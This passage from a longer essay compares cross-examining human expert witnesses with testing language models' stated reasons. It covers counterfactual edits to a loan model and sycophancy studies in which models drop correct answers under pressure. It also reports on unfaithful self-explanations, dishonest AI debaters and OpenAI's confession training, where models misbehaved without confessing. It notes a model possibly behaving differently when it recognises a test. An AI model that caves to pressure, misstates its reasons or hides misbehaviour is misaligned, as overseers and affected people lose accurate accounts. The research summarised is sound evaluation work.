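The pressure of cross-examination can also change a witness's answers. Valentine and Maras tested this in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011). Their participants watched a mock crime on video, and some then discussed it with another witness who introduced false details. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined them all. The questioning led them to change many of their earlier answers, including correct ones, and made them less accurate overall.

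A mostly accurate witness has more correct answers to lose under questioning than errors to fix. Suppose she has answered 80 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and pressure makes her change a quarter of each. She loses 20 correct answers. Even if every changed error becomes a correct answer, she gains only five, and her score falls from 80 to 65. Questioning improves her testimony only if it changes her errors at more than four times the rate at which it changes her correct answers.

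These were ordinary people remembering a video. An engineer can consult her report and may have testified many times, so she is probably less likely to change her answers under cross-examination. The danger is greater when lawyers ask about things her notes don't cover, such as when she first suspected that the lorry was overloaded.

A gentler method may work better for such questions. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) repeated Johansson and Hall's photograph-swapping experiment with 30 students. Each student made 15 choices, and the experimenter swapped the photograph in three of them. After two of the swaps, the experimenter asked why the student had chosen the photograph. After the other swap, the experimenter kept the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes.

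The interviewer had the students recall the moment when they first saw the two faces and describe which face they looked at first, which part of it they looked at, and what happened just before they decided. The interviewer never asked why they chose as they did, and brought them back to that moment when they drifted into general explanations. Afterwards the students turned the photograph over.

The students detected 20 of 25 swaps after these interviews, compared with 16 of 48 after the ordinary question. Those totals include swaps they identified only after the experimenter told them about the trick. They noticed eight of the 25 swaps immediately after an interview and five of the 48 without one, so the rate was still about three times as high with the guided interview.

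The result has other possible explanations. The interviewer had made the swap and might have unintentionally hinted at it, although Petitmengin and colleagues say they checked the recordings to make sure the questions contained no hints about the faces. The interviews also had students recall the photographs repeatedly, whereas the ordinary answers took a minute at most. No students faced half an hour of hostile questions, so we can't tell from this study whether the friendly tone helped or the repeated recall was enough. Remembering the steps of a choice is also different from knowing what caused it, as with the shoppers and the stockings.

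Lawyers could nevertheless ask the same kind of questions as the interviewers did. If a lawyer asks the engineer why she concluded that the lorry was overloaded, she can just repeat her report. If the lawyer asks which file she opened first, and what she believed before she opened the second, her answers might show that she had settled on overloading before she saw any measurements. A lawyer could ask such questions in a deposition, but the interviews depended on the students' willingness to cooperate. An expert who knows that the other side will use her answers against her has good reason to be guarded.

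### Experts questioned together

Some courts have tried to make the questioning of experts less combative by having rival experts testify at the same time, a method called concurrent evidence or, among lawyers, hot-tubbing. ICAEW's *Concurrent expert evidence*, a guide from the English accountants' institute, describes how it works in England. Before the hearing, the experts write a joint statement of the points on which they still disagree. They then take the oath together and discuss those points, with the judge leading the discussion.

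This partly answers Hardwig's objection. When one engineer concedes that she did not measure the fourth girder, the other can say at once whether that matters, and she can reply. The judge then hears an expert's assessment of the concession straight away, while a jury watching a lawyer's cross-examination may not hear one until much later in the trial, if at all.

The method remains largely untested with juries. The Civil Jury Project's *Back to Back Experts Fact Sheet* (2016) notes that it is common in Australia, but not in jury trials there. The fact sheet found only a few American examples, including a 2003 federal case in Massachusetts, and no American studies of the results.

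*Testing the waters* (Perillo, Perillo and colleagues, 2021) examined whether concurrent testimony reduces experts' loyalty to their own side. The study followed experts through a mock case about whether a defendant was criminally responsible, from the first referral to the testimony. Some testified concurrently, some in the traditional way and some as court-appointed experts. The researchers expected the concurrent experts' opinions to converge. Instead, experts who initially favoured the prosecution or the defence remained biased towards that side however they testified, and the bias did not weaken as the case went on.

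The likely reason is that the bias arises early, when an expert first learns who is asking, and a polite discussion at the hearing comes too late to prevent it. This seriously limits how much such discussions can do to make experts' reasons more faithful. It matters less for checking whether their reasons are sound, because a biased engineer can still point out a real mistake in a rival's calculation. The experiment did not test whether judges reach better decisions after hearing such exchanges.

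Having a judge question the expert may also have a drawback in jury trials. Austin cites a 1991 experiment in which jurors remembered more of an expert's testimony, and found it more interesting, when lawyers for both sides questioned an expert hired by one side than when a judge questioned a court-appointed expert.

### The price of a good question

A lawyer can't ask about a flaw that nobody has recognised, and the experiments with lawyers suggest that legal training is not enough to recognise one. Before the deposition, an opposing expert can explain to the lawyer that a victim's blood type may mask an attacker's, or that a psychologist should not know what score to expect. The opposing expert may therefore be more useful for preparing questions than for testifying, because jurors who hear both experts may just decide that experts disagree.

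Both the rival expert and the expert being questioned have to be paid. In federal court, the side that takes an expert's deposition normally pays for the expert's time. At Autenrieth's rate of $475 an hour, seven hours would cost $3,325, not counting lawyers' fees.

Records matter even to an opponent with plenty of money. Without the town's files, the lorry owner's lawyers would not know to ask about the bridge's fourth girder, and without an old transcript, they could not show that the engineer had once insisted on measuring every girder. Cross-examination could not have exposed some of the worst errors in Garrett and Neufeld's cases at the time. In 13 of the cases, the prosecution's analysts had withheld forensic evidence that favoured the defendant, and it came to light only after the trial.

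Cross-examination also requires a trial. Garrett and Neufeld cite figures showing that 68 per cent of murder convictions and 84 per cent of convictions for serious rape offences came from plea bargains. In those cases, no jury heard anyone question the laboratory's report. Most civil cases also end without a trial, although the prospect of a damaging cross-examination can affect the terms of a settlement.

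In Houston, thousands of claims made it worthwhile for lawyers to pursue one expert through his chat logs. A person with a single small claim would have had much the same right to question him, but might not have found a lawyer willing to do it.

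## What questioning a model finds and misses

Questioning an expert is expensive, but an automated investigation of a language model can cost as little as a dollar or two. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model investigates another. The investigating model gives the other model each prompt 30 times, looks for odd behaviour in the responses, and then edits the prompt to find the cause.

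In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program. One line of the program picks a random whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for example by ending it at 9. The program called its two inputs "max" and "min". When the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered it. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

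A model normally starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so a questioner can ask it the same question a thousand times, or question several copies that have no access to one another's answers. The questioner can also save a conversation, return to an earlier point in it and ask a different question. The lawyers in Houston could not do this with Autenrieth, who would have remembered their earlier questions.

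### A loan refused for low income

Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan to a woman who earns £24,000, with the stated reason that her income is too low. Her lawyer suspects that the real reason was her postcode. He submits her application 1,000 times unchanged, 1,000 times with an income of £40,000, 1,000 times with a wealthier postcode, and 1,000 times with both changes. Everything else stays the same.

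| Income | Refusals with her postcode | Refusals with a wealthier postcode |
|---|---|---|
| £24,000 | 920 | 300 |
| £40,000 | 810 | 120 |

The higher income raises her chance of a loan from 8 to 19 per cent, while the wealthier postcode raises it to 70 per cent. Income had some effect, so the model's explanation was not false, but it would mislead her about what to do next, because a large pay rise would help her much less than moving house.

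The number of runs matters because a model's answers vary at random. If the refusal rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* runs each, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between them is about

1.96 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*)

For the 11-point effect of income, that comes to 3 points with 1,000 runs but 17 points with 30. With 30 runs, the lawyer could not tell the effect of income from chance, although the 62-point effect of the postcode would still be obvious. Karvonen and colleagues, who used 30 responses, counted an edit as changing the model's behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 points.

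A different pattern would be easier to miss. Suppose the model refuses 92 per cent of low earners in the woman's postcode and 5 per cent of everybody else. Raising her income gets her the loan, so the stated reason passes the test. But changing her postcode to a wealthier one would also get her the loan, because a low income counts against her only in her current postcode. A lawyer who varied only her income would not discover this.

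An edit can also change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the edit's content. Karvonen and colleagues found cases where almost any rewording changed the output. In one, a story's main character switched from Sarah to Anna. The lawyer should therefore also test a trivial edit, such as an extra blank line. If that changes as many decisions as changing the postcode does, he has found an unstable model but no evidence of discrimination.

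*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether such tests suit models' explanations of themselves, and notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate. The lawyer can reduce that problem by asking for an explanation in every run or in none.

### Explanations as predictions

The loan test checks a single explanation. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) measured how often explanations pass by treating them as predictions of the model's other answers. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes-or-no questions and explain their answers, then asked them related questions. Human readers worked out what answer each explanation implied for the related questions.

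The models gave the implied answer about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In one failure, GPT-4 said it was hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries seldom eat pork, but then said pork belly was not hard to find there.

People's ratings of how plausible a model's explanation sounded had almost no correlation with how well the explanation predicted the model's other answers. A convincing explanation is therefore very weak evidence that the model's other answers will be consistent with it.

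The 80 per cent figure may flatter the explanations, because a reader might have predicted many of the answers without them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, allowed for this. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Five other models then predicted how the first would answer a similar case in which one or two facts were different. They did this once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the avoidable error that the explanation removed:

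gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 78 per cent with it, the gain is 8 points out of a possible 30, or 27 per cent. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across the models. By subject, they averaged 43 per cent for diabetes and 6 per cent for moral dilemmas. When a model answers inconsistently, no explanation can bring the gain to 100 per cent. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible gain was about 78 per cent, and the measured gain was 36 per cent.

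Depending on the model, roughly 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men despite that principle.

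On the income questions, explanations were more likely to mislead when the changed fact was education or occupation, but not when it was sex or race. This might give a lender's customers some comfort, because it suggests that the models mostly struggled to describe complicated judgments and were not hiding prejudice. But the result is an average over many cases, so it is weak evidence of how one lender's model treats one postcode.

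The predictors in this experiment were all models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar comparison that also included human users, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

Mayne and colleagues also asked, much as Nisbett and Wilson did, whether a model's explanation is better than an observer's. They replaced each explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. The models' own explanations did better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This advantage is real but small, since the substitutes delivered roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. So most of what a reader learns from a model's explanation is what any capable model would have said about the case.

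Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers. Other models trained on the same data predicted the changes just as well. The two tests differ enough that both results could be right.

A questioner can also ask the model to predict what change would reverse its decision, then make that change and check the result. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used similar consistency checks and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the task. In 2025 Harry Mayne and others found that models could usually name a change that worked, but it was far bigger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they tended to name one that was too small to work. The refused applicant might be told that she needs to earn £200,000, or that £24,500 would be enough when it wouldn't. Her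 lawyer would get a better answer by submitting the application with a range of incomes and seeing where the refusals stop.

### Correct answers that change under challenge

When a questioner shows doubt, as lawyers often do, a model may abandon a correct answer. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user whatever the evidence. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Are You Sure?* with their FlipFlop experiment. They had ten models answer multiple-choice and similar questions, then challenged each answer without offering evidence. The models changed 46 per cent of their answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. GPT-4 did better than most, changing 13 per cent of its answers and losing 6 points.

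Current models give in to pressure much less often on questions they can check. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 200 questions and, after each one, pushed a particular answer three times. When that answer contradicted a plain fact, the models adopted it in 1.3 per cent of conversations. On logic puzzles where refuting it meant combining many clues, they adopted it in 29.7 per cent. On personal choices, which have no correct answer, they endorsed the user's preference in 77 per cent.

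The models gave way mostly on hard puzzles they could not solve, adopting the wrong answer in 35.5 per cent of those conversations, compared with 3.5 per cent for puzzles they could solve. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning for these tests. When they switched it on at full strength for two models, the rates on the hard puzzles fell from 19.2 and 12.5 per cent to zero.

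A model can verify a puzzle's solution, but it is less clear how these results apply to professional judgments, such as whether 3M's technicians took enough care. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested looser questions in conversations of five exchanges, with a simulated user who adapted to the model's replies. Eight recent models failed in 26 to 64 per cent of the scenarios. These failures include flattery and slanted advice as well as changed answers, and nearly all came after the first reply. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4 per cent of scenarios with ordinary instructions but 3.1 per cent when told to put accuracy first. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore strongly influence how firmly the model holds its position.

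*SPINE* (2026) pressured models for longer and found that they were better at resisting unethical requests than at correcting false facts, probably because their training penalises giving in to unethical requests more directly than failing to correct false facts.

The studies seem to disagree about whether wording matters. In the FlipFlop experiment, "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered the models' accuracy by about 7 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23. But Yang and colleagues found that emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than plain repetition. The results probably differ because Yang's simulated user disagreed with the model in every version, whereas only some of the FlipFlop challenges did. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of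 answers and a false assertion changed 15 to 34 per cent, which fits this explanation.

A detailed wrong argument may be even more dangerous. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested three kinds of misleading suggestion, and the most damaging was a faulty worked solution written by another model. A lawyer could easily supply one with help from a hired expert or a second model.

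Challenging a model can also correct its mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told small open-weight models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before answering again. Let *a* be the share of first answers that were right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the challenge corrected, and *k* the share of right answers that the model abandoned. The change in accuracy is

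(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

One model answered 66 per cent of questions correctly before it was challenged (*a* = 0.66). When allowed a long reply to the challenge, it corrected 43.2 per cent of its errors (*c* = 0.432) but changed 13.6 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones (*k* = 0.136), so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When limited to 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3 per cent of its errors and its accuracy did not rise. The challenge improves accuracy whenever *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), which is 76 per cent for the long replies.

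A mostly accurate human witness becomes less accurate if pressure makes her change right and wrong answers at the same rate. This model became more accurate because it corrected wrong answers about three times as often as it abandoned right ones.

*Not One Belief* (2026) reported a less hopeful result. Bare challenges made models abandon correct answers, and neither challenges nor repeated questions fixed the wrong ones. The kind of question may explain the difference, because further thought can fix a calculation error but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

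A changed answer may not reflect a change in the reasoning. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, put Qwen3-32B through eight rounds of pressure. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, when the model first switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it still reached the right answer in its trace about half the time. In one case, after being asked "Are you sure?", the model again concluded in its trace that tonsil tissue is found in the place described by option C, but replied with option D. Without the trace, a reader would miss this contradiction and probably think the model had reconsidered the evidence.

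### Asking a model why

When the refused applicant asks the model to explain its decision, the model writes a new piece of text based on the conversation so far. It keeps no separate record of what produced the refusal. Some services also remove the earlier reasoning trace before the next reply, so the model has to explain the decision without it. The explanation may still be right, because the same model, given the same application, may well respond to the same facts. But it may also be a plausible guess, like the shoppers' reasons for choosing a pair of stockings.

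Suppose a model refuses a woman's loan application. Her lawyer can test how stable its explanation is by making 100 copies of the conversation up to the refusal and asking why in each one. If 60 answers cite her income, 25 her debts and 15 her short credit history, at least some must be incomplete or wrong, because they all explain the same refusal. If all 100 cite her income, they could still share a mistake. To find out, the lawyer would have to change the income in the application and see whether the model still refuses.

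Taking a model's most common answer to a repeated question is not reliable either. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, asked four models the same 100 school maths problems up to 20 times each. Taking the most common of five answers raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 78 to 90 per cent but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78 to 74 per cent.

Mehta also reports that Claude's reasoning became much more faithful, as its score rose from 0.27 to 0.89. The score is the share of individual answers that differ from the one the model gives when it isn't allowed to reason. Its average should not depend on how many times somebody asks the model, so the rise probably comes from a measurement problem.

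The freedom to ask again is just as useful to the lender. Suppose each phrasing of the question has a one-in-ten chance of producing a statement that the postcode played no part. If the attempts are independent, a lender who tries 20 phrasings has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one such statement (1 − 0.9²⁰). The lender could then show a court only that conversation and leave out the other 19, whereas a lawyer who asked a human witness the same question 20 times at a deposition would leave a transcript of every attempt. The two sides could prevent this by agreeing beforehand on the wording and the number of runs, and reporting every result.

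### Models that question models

Another model can write the questions. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, borrowed the idea of cross-examination to catch factual errors. In one example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examining model asks who the god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife was, and whether Greek mythology has other gods of marriage. The first model answers that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, which contradicts its claim. The examining model can ask follow-up questions before deciding whether the claim is correct.

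This method caught more than 70 per cent of false claims, and more than 80 per cent of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught between 18 and 36 per cent. The examiner doesn't need more knowledge than the model it questions, and can be the same model with different instructions. But the method works by exposing contradictions, so it will miss an error that the model repeats consistently. It also tests whether a claim is true, so it can miss a false account of how the model reached a correct answer.

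In AI debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, tested this in 2020 with people playing the debaters. They found that a dishonest debater could use a word ambiguously and, once the opponent objected, settle on whichever meaning was convenient. They proposed a form of cross-examination in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent from before the objection. The copy doesn't know where the argument is heading, so it can't choose its definitions to get around the objection.

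The same researchers then found that a dishonest debater can present an argument so long and complicated that neither side can locate the error in it. Questioning an earlier copy does not help, because the copy can't locate the error either.

Later experiments showed that debate can still help judges reach the right answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate, and model judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. A Google DeepMind study that year also found that debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but its results on other kinds of task were mixed. Jurors, like Khan's judges, often depend on others to tell them what the evidence contains. But a debater can win with good arguments that had nothing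 to do with how it first reached its answer, so debate is better at testing whether a model's arguments are sound than whether they are its actual reasons.

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described a method they call confessions, meant to make models more honest about their own behavior. After giving its normal answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards this report only for honesty, and nothing in it can lower the reward for the original answer. Google's training run penalized mentions of a shortcut, so the model got more reward when it didn't mention the shortcut. Mayne and colleagues list confessions among several recent ways of training models to report on themselves more accurately.

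In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found that the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If it misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, for example, it failed to confess in 22 per cent of the cases where it misbehaved.

The training also depends on a grader that can tell whether a confession is honest. A grader can see that a model broke a rule or invented a source, but it cannot easily tell whether a postcode affected a loan decision. Confessions are therefore better at revealing what a model did than what influenced it.

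### Checking the account against internal states

Researchers have also tried to check a model's account by looking inside it. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translated a model's internal states into the words that each state makes the model more likely to produce. They compared traces that earlier researchers had labelled faithful or unfaithful and trained a simple detector on the differences. In one set of traces, for example, the states for faithful reasoning were closer to words such as "text", "provided" and "assess".

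The detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on faithful and on unfaithful traces, averaged about 0.75 with one model's internal states and 0.74 with another's. Guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.62 on biomedical questions to 0.88 on a set of hint tests. A detector that scored 0.75 on both kinds of trace would wrongly flag a quarter of the faithful ones and miss a quarter of the unfaithful ones. The detector in the study did better than language models asked to judge the text, but those models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

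Even these figures may exaggerate how much the method reveals about a model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues fed finished text to a small open-weight model and read its states, rather than recording a model's states while it was writing. Often a different model had written the text, so the states came from a reader of the text rather than its writer. The best results came from traces that counted as faithful if they acknowledged the hint, so the detector may partly have been picking up that acknowledgement, which is already visible in the text.

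Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three other tools for interpreting internal states helped a model predict if a particular edit would change another model's behaviour. None of them improved its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The same tools had worked well in earlier studies, in which researchers trained a model to have a strange habit and then used the tools to find it. Such habits apparently leave more obvious traces than ordinary behaviour does.

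To measure something like the effect of a postcode, editing the application is easier and more reliable than reading the model's internal states. Tools that read those states would be most valuable where no simple edit exists. For instance, a model might treat applicants more fairly when it classifies its input as a test. A lawyer has no obvious way to remove that classification and run the model again.

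## Who can be held liable for a stated reason

The refused applicant's lawyer may be able to show through tests that the lender's model gave a misleading reason, but that alone doesn't mean anyone will be punished for it. Liability can improve a stated reason before anybody tests it. An engineer who knows she could lose money or her licence over a mistake has a motive to measure the fourth girder, even if no lawyer ever asks about it.

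### Giving one's word

*Getting told and being believed* (Moran, 2005) distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. Rust on a girder is evidence of weakness whether or not anyone intends it to be. An engineer who tells a resident that the bridge is weak also freely assures him that this is true and takes responsibility for the claim. In an example from the philosopher Nickel, someone who believes Frost's claim that a library doesn't have Shakespeare's diaries takes Frost's word for it rather than weighing it as one more piece of evidence.

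An assurance is unreliable if the speaker is careless or ignorant. The resident needs some reason to think the engineer takes her responsibility seriously, and the threat of a penalty can provide one.

When a bridge inspector writes that she passed a bridge because corrosion has removed less than a tenth of the steel, she vouches both that the figure is right and that it was her reason for passing the bridge. A second inspection can prove the figure wrong, but it is much harder to prove that she had a different reason. Most penalties in practice are therefore for errors in the evidence or the argument.

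A model can output the words "I assure you", but it faces no penalty if the assurance is false. Its output may still be good evidence, like the reading on a pressure gauge. An outsider who wants someone to vouch for the output needs a person to adopt it, as Autenrieth did when he signed ChatGPT's draft.

### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Stating a reason can also change what people do next. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, uses this to answer the argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold software to a double standard. Peters accepts that people often misreport their reasons. But they tend to act on the reasons they have given, partly because others criticise them when they don't. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will find it awkward to hire someone equally inexperienced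 the next day. If she starts rejecting inexperienced applicants, her explanation becomes true of her later decisions, even if it was false of the first.

Peters cites follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. When participants who had been tricked saw the same two faces again, they kept choosing the face they had defended, although they had originally rejected it. In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback indicating that they had endorsed the opposite of their real political opinions. Many accepted it, and the change in their views lasted at least a week, especially if they had given reasons for their supposed opinions.

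These results support the claim that stated reasons influence later choices. They also show that people can commit themselves to a reason that originated in a trick. Following that reason in later decisions does not help the first applicant, whose rejection had some other cause.

Peters also infers that people usually keep to their stated reasons, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. This evidence is weak when nobody sees all of a person's decisions. Nobody had grounds to accuse the Plymouth doctors of inconsistency until researchers compared their stated policies with their ratings. Inconsistency is easier to detect in experts who testify, because opposing lawyers can look up what they said in earlier cases.

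Peters discusses systems in which one program makes a decision and a second program explains it but cannot change how the first works. In his example, the first program predicts which prisoners will reoffend. The explanation gives age as the basis for the predictions when the basis is really ethnicity, and it stays wrong until a programmer corrects it. A language model can both make a decision and explain it. Any rule it writes becomes part of the text from which it computes its next answer, so the rule could influence that answer.

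Suppose the lender's model refuses a loan to the woman who earns £24,000, and its written output states that it lends to anyone earning at least £25,000. The next applicant lives in the same postcode and earns £26,000. A lawyer submits the second application 1,000 times in each of three ways, with the following imaginary results.

| What the model has before it | Loans granted |
|---|---|
| The second application alone, in a new session | 400 |
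| The first application, its refusal and its stated rule, then the second application | 900 |
| The second application in a new session, with the same rule described as another bank's policy | 880 |

The stated rule poorly describes how the model treats applicants in new sessions. The rule has a large effect when the model can read it, but another bank's rule has almost the same effect, so the model seems to be following the text it is given rather than applying a rule because it stated it earlier. An applicant might not care about that difference, but she would care that the first row applies to her, because lenders normally start a new session for each person.

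The lender could paste the rule into every session. That would make the model's decisions more predictable, but the lender would be the one keeping the promise, and could delete the rule at any time without telling applicants.

### What an expert risks in an American court

A witness commits perjury by knowingly making a false statement under oath about something that matters to the case, so an expert's honest mistake is not perjury. If the statement is an opinion, prosecutors have to prove that the expert didn't hold it, which is difficult without evidence such as an email contradicting it.

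Prosecutions of experts are rare. In one well-known exception, prosecutors charged Larry Stewart, a Secret Service laboratory director, in 2004 with falsely testifying at the trial of the businesswoman Martha Stewart that he had taken part in ink tests carried out by a colleague. A jury acquitted him. Colleagues and laboratory records can show who performed a test, but there is seldom any record of what convinced an expert.

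Suing a witness is harder still. Briscoe was tried for a burglary in Bloomington, Indiana. LaHue, a police officer, testified that he thought a partial print on a stolen item would match at most 50 to 100 people in the city, and that Briscoe was among them. Briscoe was convicted, and sued LaHue for perjury under a federal civil rights law. In *Briscoe v. LaHue* (1983), the US Supreme Court ruled that the law did not allow such a claim, because witnesses had traditionally had absolute immunity from damages.

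The usual defence of this immunity is that witnesses who fear a lawsuit may refuse to testify, or slant their evidence in favour of whoever might sue them. In 2012 the US Supreme Court applied the same immunity to grand jury witnesses and reasoned that other penalties, chiefly for perjury, were enough to deter lies. The perjury penalty is not very reassuring for expert opinions, because it is hard to prove that an expert didn't believe the opinion they gave.

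The immunity covers testimony, but American courts have allowed suits over evidence that an analyst allegedly fabricated before trial. In 2004, for example, a federal appeals court let Jeffrey Pierce, whom DNA had cleared after 15 years in prison, sue the Oklahoma City police chemist who had examined the hairs in his case. *The Case Against Section 1983 Immunity for Witnesses Who Conspire* argues that witnesses who conspire with officials to present perjured testimony should also lose immunity.

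Some states also let clients sue the experts they hired. Pennsylvania's highest court allowed this in 1999, after an expert's mistake in calculating lost profits wrecked his client's case. However, if an expert misleads a jury in the client's favour, the other side is harmed and usually cannot sue the expert.

### A signature under pressure

England went further with the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Jones v Kaney* (2011). A car had hit Jones in 2001, and his solicitors hired Kaney, a clinical psychologist, who reported that he had post-traumatic stress disorder. The psychiatrist for the driver's side thought Jones was exaggerating. A judge told the two experts to prepare a joint statement, and they signed one stating that Jones did not have the disorder and that Kaney had found him deceitful. Jones settled for much less than he might otherwise have received.

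Jones's solicitors asked Kaney how this fitted with her earlier assessments. According to Crown Office Chambers (2017), she replied that the opposing expert had drafted the statement, that it did not reflect what she had agreed on the telephone, and that she had felt some pressure to accept it. Fenwick Elliott (2011) adds that she really thought Jones had been evasive rather than deceptive, and that he had suffered from the disorder but had recovered, so by her own account she had signed conclusions she did not hold.

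The justices voted five to two to abolish experts' immunity from claims for breach of duty. The majority saw no conflict between an expert's duty of care to the client and the duty to be honest with the court. They also noted that barristers had lost a similar immunity without a surge in claims. Lord Hope and Lady Hale dissented, partly because they feared that disappointed litigants would bring worthless suits. The decision allowed Jones's claim to go ahead but did not settle whether Kaney had been negligent.

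*Case Comment* (Montgomery, 2011) describes the change as covering at least claims by a litigant to whom the expert owed a duty. Jones could sue because he was Kaney's client. If she had exaggerated his illness and won him too much money, he would have had no complaint, and the driver could not have relied on her duty to Jones. The ruling therefore gives experts a stronger reason to avoid careless mistakes that hurt their own side, but opposing parties and jurors mostly need protection from mistakes that help that side.

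### Sally Clark and the doctors who testified

Professional bodies can punish experts whom nobody can sue, although the results are hard to predict. In 1999 a jury convicted Sally Clark, an English solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons, who had died in 1996 and 1998. Sir Roy Meadow, a prominent paediatrician, testified that the chance of one unexplained cot death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He squared this to get a chance of 1 in 73 million for two.

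The correct calculation is:

P(two deaths) = P(first death) × P(second death | first death)

Meadow's version assumes that a first death does not affect the risk of a second. If brothers share a hidden weakness, the second death is more likely once the first has occurred. If its probability were then 1 in 100, for instance, the chance of both deaths would be about 1 in 850,000. The study he relied on included a warning that its figures left out other factors that might run in families, but the jurors saw only a table from it.

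Even a correct figure for the chance of two natural deaths would not have been the chance that Clark was innocent, because double murders are rare too. If one mother in 146 million killed two babies, two natural deaths would be twice as likely as two murders, even at 1 in 73 million.

The prosecution's pathologist, Alan Williams, had also failed to disclose laboratory results showing bacteria in several parts of Harry's body, including the fluid around his brain and spine, which is normally sterile. The Court of Appeal quashed both convictions in January 2003 because of these results. LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, a case summary from London's criminal defence solicitors, says the court thought the statistics would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal. Clark died of acute alcohol intoxication in March 2007, according to Understanding Uncertainty.

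Her father reported Meadow to the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. The council found him guilty of serious professional misconduct and ordered his removal from the medical register. In February 2006 the High Court overturned the finding. LCCSA's *In the Media* (2006) reports that the judge also held that experts should not face discipline over their evidence unless a judge refers them. According to the Judicial Communications Office's *Media summary of Judgment* (2006), the Court of Appeal rejected this immunity that October, but decided by two to one that Meadow had not committed serious professional misconduct. Foster's *Expert immunity after GMC v Meadow* (2006) notes that the council had not found that he meant to mislead the court.

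The General Medical Council barred Williams from forensic work for the Home Office and coroners for three years, though it cleared him of bad faith and let him keep his hospital practice. Davis (2007) upheld the decision in *Williams v General Medical Council*. Williams had honestly believed that the bacteria had nothing to do with Harry's death, but he should have disclosed the results because other experts might reasonably disagree.

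Neither doctor faced punishment for misreporting what had convinced him. The judges at Clark's first appeal thought Meadow's opinion rested on the medical findings rather than the statistics. If they were right, the number he gave the jury was not his real reason for thinking she was guilty. The complaint against him, however, was that the number was misleading. A rule requiring experts to disclose evidence is much easier to enforce than one requiring them to describe their own thinking accurately, because a panel can compare an expert's report with the laboratory file.

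### What discredited testimony costs

Donald Austin, an American neurosurgeon, testified that another surgeon's carelessness must have caused a patient's permanent nerve damage, and that most neurosurgeons would agree. Austin had done 25 to 30 operations of that kind in more than 30 years. The surgeon he accused had done 700, and only this one had caused such an injury. The jury sided with the surgeon, who complained to the American Association of Neurological Surgeons. The association suspended Austin for six months. He sued it and gave a figure for his losses.

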